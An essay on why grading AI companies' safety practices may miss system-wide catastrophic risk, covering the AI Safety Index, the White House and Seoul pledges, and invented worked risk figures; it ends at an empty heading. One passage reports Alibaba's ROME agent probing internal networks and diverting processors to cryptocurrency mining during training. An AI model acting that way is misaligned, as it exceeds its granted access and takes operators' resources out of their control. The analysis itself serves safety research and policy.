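# Why grading AI companies on responsibility may miss system-level catastrophic risk

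## What a company's grade measures and what total risk depends on

AI safety grades are public assessments of how responsibly AI companies build and release their models. Independent organisations award them, based largely on what the companies publish about themselves. The grades cover areas like testing for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and openness about incidents. Much of the concern behind them is about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or the collapse of vital systems. Critics object that much of this risk comes from competition, the spread of capabilities and the open release of models. If they are right, total risk (the chance of catastrophe from all AI developers and users together) can rise while every company earns a decent grade.

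### Developers, frameworks, open weights and scorecards

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California's law SB 53 defines the term more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the law's duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Capability does not closely follow the computing threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released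 about half a year earlier.

Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of model ability that require stronger protections. OpenAI, for instance, set one at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one. Nine of them use capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. Companies often revise these policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was at version 2.2 at the time of that comparison, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

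Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, where it can filter requests and cut off users. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious retraining. Openness also has substantial benefits. Outsiders can check a developer's statements about its model, academics and safety groups can study it, more people can build on it, and the power to develop and govern AI spreads beyond a few countries and laboratories. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) discusses these benefits before the risks.

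A scorecard is a published set of grades comparing AI companies' safety practices. The best-known example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses a panel of outside experts to grade nine companies. The non-profit SaferAI rates only companies' safety frameworks. These grades measure how careful a company is, as far as outsiders can see. They don't measure how likely the company is to cause a disaster, which also depends on how capable its models are and who can get hold of them. A careful company with the strongest model in the world can earn the best grade and still pose more danger than a company that fails for lack of a published policy but whose models are too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

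### Harm that no single actor causes

Discussions of AI risk have commonly divided it into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds a third category, structural risk. Misuse covers people who apply AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. Accidents cover systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one person whose better conduct would have made it much less likely. Structural risk arises from incentives and from interactions among many actors and systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a risk as structural if its level would stay roughly the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope had grown so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow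 moving.

Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent but still disputed reading, Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions. The railways worked as their builders intended. AI might similarly strain nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis lets one state track another's hidden missiles, both have more reason to escalate early in a crisis, and any war that follows need not involve an AI system.

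Competitive and organizational pressure can also make a company's technology less safe. In Uber's fatal self-driving crash of early 2018, the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make their car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. A grader with access to Uber's engineering work would have found the disabled braking and rightly marked the company down, but the market pressure behind the decision would have remained, at Uber and at its rivals.

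The crash was also an accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, acknowledges that the categories overlap, and that "structural" has vague boundaries if it means only that structural causes matter more than usual. The word is most useful when it means that correcting one actor will do little to reduce the risk.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, sort harms by accountability instead. They begin with a yes-or-no question: does a unified group, such as a company or an army, bear primary accountability for creating the technology? If so, they ask whether its creators expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they act for a state. The answers lead to five types:

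- AI whose impact is bigger than its creators expected
- AI whose impact is worse than its creators expected
- wilful indifference to side effects
- criminal weaponisation
- weaponisation by states

If no such group exists, Critch and Russell classify the harm as diffusion of responsibility. Many scattered creators have built the technology, and none is uniquely accountable for making or using it, as in a tragedy of the commons. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

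Critch and Russell also tell a longer, fictional story. Competing firms sell software that automates management. Companies that adopt it move faster and prefer to deal with equally fast companies, while those that keep human managers fall behind. In time the automated companies form a closed loop of production that no longer needs people as workers or customers and gradually uses up resources that people need to live. Nobody in the story chooses this outcome, and no country or company can stop it alone. The story does not show how likely this outcome is, but it does illustrate a case where a company grade would not apply, because grading a company presupposes that the answer to Critch and Russell's opening question is yes.

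### When the grades would be enough

Under some conditions, grading companies one at a time is all anyone needs. Suppose that each developer has some chance p of causing a catastrophe over a given period, that these chances are independent, and that every developer has a grade that tracks its p. The chance that a given developer causes no catastrophe is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is the product of those terms, so total risk R is what remains:

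R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Lowering any single developer's risk, p, lowers the total risk, R. With five developers at 1% each, R is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Adding a sixth, ungraded developer whose risk is 10% raises R to 14.4%.

| Situation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Five graded developers at 1% each | 4.9% |
| One of the five halves its risk | 4.4% |
| A sixth, ungraded developer at 10% joins the original five | 14.4% |
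| One graded developer then halves its risk | 14.0% |
| All five graded developers cut their risk to zero | 10.0% |
| The sixth developer halves its risk and the five stay at 1% | 9.7% |

Halving the sixth developer's risk would reduce total risk slightly more than eliminating the risk from the other five. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) likewise argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous capabilities.

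The percentages are invented, and neither scorecards nor frameworks provide real ones. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies tend to judge each kind of risk separately and often don't say how to add them up, even for a single model.

Independence is a strong assumption as well. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to end in catastrophe by 2030. They warn against reading the answers as a joint probability, since catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Correlation between developers would make the total smaller, however. If one flaw common to all five graded models would bring about the same disaster, five risks of 1% are really a single risk of 1%. As long as the individual risks stay fixed, the total for the six developers must lie between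 10%, the largest of them, and 15%, their sum. So correlation alone does not defeat grading. The simple sum fails in five other ways:

1. Some actors are not covered: Moonshot has no grade in the AI Safety Index, although its Kimi K2.6 scored about as high on Epoch's index as GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, which has one.
2. The least protected model decides the outcome: someone who wants help with a weapon can ask one model after another until one of them answers.
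3. Harms interact: an assistant that sends one person to Central Park for lunch does no harm, but, in an example from *TASRA*, a million copies giving the same advice at once produce a terribly crowded park.
4. One company's conduct depends on another's: some developers, the Future of Life Institute reports, have weakened their pledges to pause and cited what competitors do.
5. One company's advance later reaches others: since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure.

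Gaps in coverage are the easiest to repair in principle, because a scorecard can add companies, but choosing which ones to include is difficult. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions that thresholds based on a developer's size may miss important players, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. Interaction is a different problem because it adds a risk that appears in no developer's p. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes cases in which several faults in a group of systems combine into a risk greater than the total of their separate risks.

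Because companies' risks can depend on one another, a company can lower its own risk and still raise the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose one of the five graded developers delays a release and halves its own risk from 1% to 0.5%, but the customers it loses raise the sixth developer's risk from 10% to 11%. The careful company earns a better grade, while total risk rises from 14.4% to 14.9%.

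How often something like this happens is an empirical question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competitors each acting rationally does not guarantee good safety overall, but that competition does not always reduce safety. Liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the result.

### The case for grading anyway

A defender of scorecards can accept all five failures and still want grades, because every structural risk consists of decisions by identifiable actors. Executives choose the launch dates in a race, someone has to upload the weights of an open model, and Uber's engineers switched off that brake. Critics can embarrass or persuade a company's board, but they can't do either to an incentive. If one developer's conduct affects the others, pressure on that developer may also improve how the others behave. The Future of Life Institute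 says its index is meant to apply this kind of pressure. Competition may reward profit over safety, so visible and comparable grades should give companies a reputational incentive to be safer.

The word "structural" can also hide negligence. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter considered the idea that negligence, without any intent to harm, might account for most of the danger. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked there that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The word could therefore help a negligent company escape blame, even though a grader is well placed to find negligence.

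Saeri and colleagues' expert survey gives this view considerable support. The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks, alongside governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility is spread over many actors and none of them ends up accountable. But the same experts put competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, at a loss of more than $100 billion, and the panel may have attracted people already worried about AI. The estimate fell to about 7% if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The survey did not specify those efforts, so the drop does not show how much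 grades could reduce the risk.

Saeri and colleagues themselves consider voluntary action by developers insufficient, because a company that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. Grading is still useful, but it is probably not the only useful tool. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell would keep company audits, but they argue that some institution must eventually also monitor how computing systems interact across the world, looking for harmful patterns that no single company might be responsible for preventing, or even able to notice.

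## A scorecard: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its first AI Safety Index in late 2024, which graded six companies. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine. The institute publishes its method, the evidence its reviewers saw and the companies' survey answers, so outsiders can work out what would change a company's grade and whether a rise in total risk would affect it.

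### How the institute arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute started with the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

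Staff then gathered evidence up to June 3, mostly from public material such as company policies, reports on new models, benchmark results and press investigations. They also sent each company 35 questions about things outsiders rarely see, such as how its whistleblowing system works and whether its outside testers have financial ties to it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

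The index groups its evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company has run on its current models. Current Harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, military work and the company's record of incidents. Safety Frameworks covers written policies, and Existential Safety covers plans and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability includes whistleblower protection, and Information Sharing ranges from technical disclosure to lobbying.

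This edition adds coverage of military work and incidents. Alibaba's incident record, for example, describes ROME, an experimental agent that began probing internal networks during a training run and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, until a firewall flagged the traffic. Reviewers gave Alibaba credit for dealing with the problem properly.

Seven outside experts, including *TASRA* co-author Stuart Russell, award the grades. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The grading scale is absolute, so a company gains nothing when its rivals do badly. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the reviewers' numbers in each domain, and then averages the six domains.

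That last step gives each domain a sixth of the total. Existential Safety counts as much as Information Sharing, where a company can earn credit for publishing the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. If Anthropic raised its Existential Safety grade from a D+ to an A, its overall score would rise from 2.66 to about 3.1, a B.

### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential Safety | Overall grade, December 2025 |
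|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | not graded |

Only Meta improved on its December grade, while four companies fell. Some of the differences are tiny: OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

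Existential Safety was the weakest domain. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, which scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer also objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The reviewer argued that detecting a problem does not prevent it, and that focusing on the model's internals leaves out the circumstances in which people use it.

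The reviewers also found gaps in testing. Human uplift trials measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to cause harm, and no company had run one on the flagship model under review. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had credited Anthropic with the only such trials for biological risk. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. Almost no company let a truly independent party review its safety evaluations.

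These findings are valuable, but the institute has to take companies' official statements as true because it cannot verify them. Few documents show a company's safety culture, which may matter a great deal. The institute also struggles to distinguish companies that do little from those that publish little. For example, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no public record on whistleblowing. Some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies either.

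The institute also does not grade what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. This omission matters for total risk because a thief who copied the weights of the best-graded company's model would have its capabilities without any of that company's controls.

Critics have also questioned the graders. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The institute had recruited public figures to sign a statement of this kind, as Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. Another records whether the company answered the institute's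 own survey. A company might reasonably object to both indicators, but if reviewers weighted the indicators in a domain equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall grade, too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers. It argued that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. These benefits are real, but openness doesn't explain why Mistral came last. Mistral had published no safety framework, had not answered the survey and had no public whistleblowing policy, and it could fix all three while keeping its models open.

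### What would move an indicator

Some indicators depend only on how a company manages itself. Others concern conduct that reaches other developers, governments or users more directly. A third kind could exist, which would respond to the state of the industry: how many developers have reached a dangerous capability, say, or how quickly it spreads. A generous sorting gives these totals:

| Domain | Indicators | Company's own management | Conduct that reaches others | State of the industry |
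|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 28 | 9 | 0 |

Three of the nine that reach others are engagement with safety regulation, support for outside safety research, and protection against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards. The other six are published safety research, watermarking, military work, reports to governments about serious incidents, leaders' public statements about extreme risk, and endorsement of the superintelligence statement.

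Even for these nine, reviewers see mostly what the company did and very little of what followed. For support of outside research, they consider mentorship, funding and access to models, but not whether other companies' models became safer as a result. For policy engagement, they consider testimony, public statements and membership of lobbying coalitions, so a company that lobbied sincerely for a law that failed could still do well.

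The incident record comes closest to measuring something beyond the company. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty targets, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. More attackers could add more incidents to the record, and perhaps lower Anthropic's grade, even if its precautions stayed the same. But each entry concerns one company's products. If attackers moved to a model outside the index, the record of the nine graded companies might improve.

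The index's evidence on user privacy includes whether customers can run a company's frontier model on their own machines, which helps them keep data confidential. But open release also lets others remove the model's safeguards, a danger that belongs under the fine-tuning indicator. With equal weights, that indicator would make up one fifty-fourth of the overall grade, so going from an F to an A+ on it would add only 0.08 points.

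The index does not score the growth of capabilities, although the institute takes it seriously. The introduction to the 2026 report describes Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic announced these abilities in April 2026, between two editions of the index, and received an overall grade of C+ in both. The unchanged grade makes sense if it measures care, since Anthropic had restricted access to the model, but a reader who followed only the grades would have missed one of the largest changes in risk that year.

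Reviewers discuss competition in their comments. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause development unilaterally had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic kept the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, because the document was still the most detailed. The reviewers had good reason to reward the detail, but they had no separate score for how much one company's decision loosened the restraints on the others.

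### A tenth developer

Suppose a new company builds models as good as the world's best but employs no safety staff. The nine published grades would stay the same, because reviewers judge each company on its own evidence against fixed standards, and the newcomer doesn't change that evidence. Yet in the earlier example, which used invented figures, one careless newcomer nearly tripled total risk.

If an established company later relaxed its protections because the newcomer had none, reviewers would have a reason to mark down its framework. The index could therefore reflect some effects of competition, but with a delay.

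The next edition would probably include the newcomer, because the institute selects companies partly by leaderboard rank. The newcomer would score badly, though perhaps not in every domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received an F for Risk Assessment but a C- for Current Harms, where benchmark results can help a company that publishes little about dangerous capabilities. xAI received an overall score of 0.65 even though the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

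The Future of Life Institute describes industry-wide weaknesses in words but gives no industry-wide score. The average of the nine overall scores is 1.27, or a D. If the tenth company scored zero, the average would fall to 1.15, which is at least a change in the right direction.

Now suppose the newcomer is as careful as Google DeepMind and scores 2.01. The average rises to 1.35, even though one more company has a model that could cause a catastrophe. The average would also rise, to 1.52, if DeepSeek and Mistral went out of business, although anyone who had downloaded their open-weight models could keep using them. Weighting companies by capability would make the average more informative, but it would still describe how careful a typical company is.

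### Other ways of scoring companies

SaferAI rates safety frameworks on how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. In its 2025 ratings, every company scored below 35% and none was rated better than "weak", according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers awarded the grades. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be. SaferAI's narrower scope makes its results easier to interpret, because each rating describes a policy document.

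AI Lab Watch was largely the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored companies in percentages. He was uneasy about the figures, and when he announced a new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he saw it mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Someone who had worked on the site's design defended the numbers as a guide to where companies differ most. That is a fair use for them, but the percentages still don't measure danger.

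Stein-Perlman examined the security of model weights, which the institute does not grade. He concluded that companies' published plans would not adequately protect the weights of powerful AI, and that companies would probably not follow even those plans. His last newsletter, on companies' lobbying, appeared in September 2025, according to Reletter's listing *AI Lab Watch*, and the Future of Life Institute dates the site's last update to the same month. Neither source gives a reason. AI models have changed a great deal since then, and a scorecard that depends on one person can go out of date quickly.

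*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored the rules themselves. It compared 21 laws, international declarations and company frameworks with a list of 29 risks. A document scored 0 for a risk it didn't mention and 3 for one it covered with enforceable provisions. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the European Union's AI Act. But on economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's framework averaged 0.3 and Google DeepMind's averaged 0.0.

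The low scores call for some caution, because one person assigned them and the economic and systemic category includes matters such as job losses and concentrated markets, which may never lead to a catastrophe. Employment policy also doesn't obviously belong in a safety framework for dangerous models. But Franklin found almost nothing in the 21 documents about coordination in a crisis, or about rules meant to protect a whole system, as some banking rules do. His explanation is that companies write detailed provisions where safety also serves their business, but won't write binding ones about their own market power. A grader who relies on a company's framework can easily overlook the same risks.

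### Have grades changed what companies do?

Scorecards have practical uses even if they leave out much of the risk. The institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, so readers can follow a company over time. That continuity helped the institute show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause, a finding that made headlines. An engineer considering a job at Meta can learn that the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. A legislator considering mandatory audits can see how few companies arrange independent ones voluntarily.

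There is little evidence that the index also puts useful pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He pointed out that more than half the companies had answered it, after little or no interest at the start. However, the number of companies answering has not risen recently. For the December 2025 edition, Kulp reported, five of eight companies answered. For the next edition, five of nine did, with Meta answering this time and xAI no longer doing so. Answering a survey also requires much less of a company than delaying a product.

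Whistleblowing policies are a better test, because employees and outsiders can hold a company to a policy it has published. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published a full policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had made fragments public, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Campaigners cited the index in the forum post *Call on AI Companies*, which urged companies to publish their policies. By July 2026 Anthropic had published its policy. Tegmark has also mentioned Google's greater openness about its policy as an improvement.

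This is the most plausible case of a grade changing a company's conduct, but other pressures may also have contributed. OpenAI published its policy after revelations about its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and helped the institute assess these policies. The scandal explains that change better than the index does. Anthropic faced public campaigning as well as grades, and California passed a law on AI safety disclosure during the same period. Isolating the influence of any one of these pressures is hard, particularly because the index covers most of the leading developers and leaves few similar companies for comparison.

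The same problem affects apparent progress on safety frameworks. Five companies published or updated theirs before the 2026 edition, but the institute notes that American and European legal deadlines were approaching. Meta's improvement followed a change of leadership. The pledge to pause, the most demanding promise, grew weaker despite the grades, though they may have slowed the change.

Tegmark's own account of the problem is largely structural. He told Kulp that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to release products before a competitor does, and he blamed the lack of regulation for letting competition override safety. Russell said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's index page that the race for capabilities had become more extreme. Tegmark wants an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require companies to convince experts that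 a model is safe before they sell it. A company that spent longer on testing would then have less reason to fear that a rival could skip it.

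## Voluntary commitments: the White House and Seoul pledges

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index judge companies by standards the companies never agreed to, whereas the companies publicly accepted the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers have since checked how well the companies kept these commitments, which is a separate question from how much total risk there would be if every company had kept them completely.

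### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list what they promised:

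- to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers such as help with weapons or hacking (red-teaming)
- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to make AI-generated sound and images recognisable
- to report publicly on what their models can and can't do
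- to research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

The Seoul pledge went further. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how it had chosen them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, according to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

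Ten of the sixteen were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025.

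Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul pledge. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu agreed at the time. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Much of the wording resembles Seoul's, including promises of red-teaming and transparency, and one passage covers the safety of open-source projects. Singer found one large difference, which is that the Chinese commitments, unlike Seoul's, do not centre on red lines and what a company will do when a model reaches them.

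### How well they kept their word

Wang and colleagues checked the White House pledges by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. Two of the researchers independently scored all sixteen companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

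Some of the high marks mean little. Companies averaged 92% for making AI-generated sound and images recognisable as such, but half of them had no models that produce either. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues could not separate the pledge's effects from what the companies would have done without it.

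Companies scored worst on securing model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.) A zero does not prove that a company's security is poor, because the companies never promised to publish their security measures and too much detail could help a thief. Still, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all disclosed something.

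An older study, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), compared six companies' safety policies with 42 good practices listed by the British government. The government published its list in October 2023, and the companies released their policies on the same day. Fifteen researchers made the comparison. A policy earned two points for each practice it clearly met and one for each it might have met, for a maximum of 84.

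| Company | White House pledges, evidence to end of 2024 | British list of practices, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 82% |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the British study) | 77% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 75% |
| Amazon | 67% | 58% |
| Meta | 67% | 48% |

Meta did much worse on the British list, where it lost most of its points on securing weights and preventing misuse. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues connect this to Meta's support for open release. None of the six companies, including Anthropic with its score of 82%, met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly. Such preparation could matter a great deal in an emergency.

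Compliance with the Seoul pledge was patchy from the start. At the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet some part of the pledge. By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks for twelve. Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

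A company could also publish a framework that left out the central promise. In its comparison of the twelve, METR found that only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft set conditions for halting both deployment and development. So about a year and a half after Seoul, six of the twenty signatories had published such conditions.

The frameworks were also vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve for SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores may be low partly because AI risk management is a young field, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. In many frameworks, companies commit only that they "may consider"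 serious steps such as pausing development, so it would be hard to show that they had broken the commitment.

These scores assess documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews. An earlier pledge gave some reason for doubt. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

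### What perfect compliance would have secured

If every signatory had kept every promise, companies would have tested their models more thoroughly, weights would have been harder to steal, and some models might never have appeared. Those results would have been worthwhile, but total risk could still have risen, partly because the pledges were limited in whom and what they covered.

The Seoul pledge applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If the best model in the world in 2025 can help with a biological attack, its developer has to assess that risk. A company that builds an equally dangerous model in 2027 may not have to, because by then the model is no longer near the frontier. The promises of the first White House signatories had a similar gap, because they covered only models more powerful than any already released. The September 2023 version instead covered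 models more powerful than the company's own best.

Both pledges also call for protecting "proprietary and unreleased" weights. A company that publishes its weights does not break that promise, although anyone can then obtain them without stealing them.

More importantly, nobody set a limit on the companies' combined risk. Each Seoul signatory chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". If ten developers each kept their chance of causing a catastrophe just under 0.1% a year, and these chances were independent, the combined risk would be about 1% a year, or about 9.5% over a decade. If society wanted the total to stay below 0.1% a year, all ten could keep their promises and still exceed that limit about tenfold. An equal share of the limit would be about 0.01% a year for each developer.

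The share also shrinks as developers join. With twenty companies, the number that had signed the Seoul pledge by February 2025, it would be 0.005%. But the pledge doesn't require existing companies to tighten their thresholds when a new one arrives, or the new company to fit within a common limit.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit for one activity has to be stricter than a limit for all such activities together, using the example of a limit divided among rocket launches. They also consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. A company naturally sees the benefits of its own model more clearly than the share of society's risk limit that the model uses up.

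On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, said they aimed to develop shared thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields. They hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France. Six months after the French summit, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Even a shared threshold would have solved only part of the problem, because if all ten developers in the example had adopted the same limit of 0.1%, the total risk would still have been about 1%.

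### Could anyone divide a limit?

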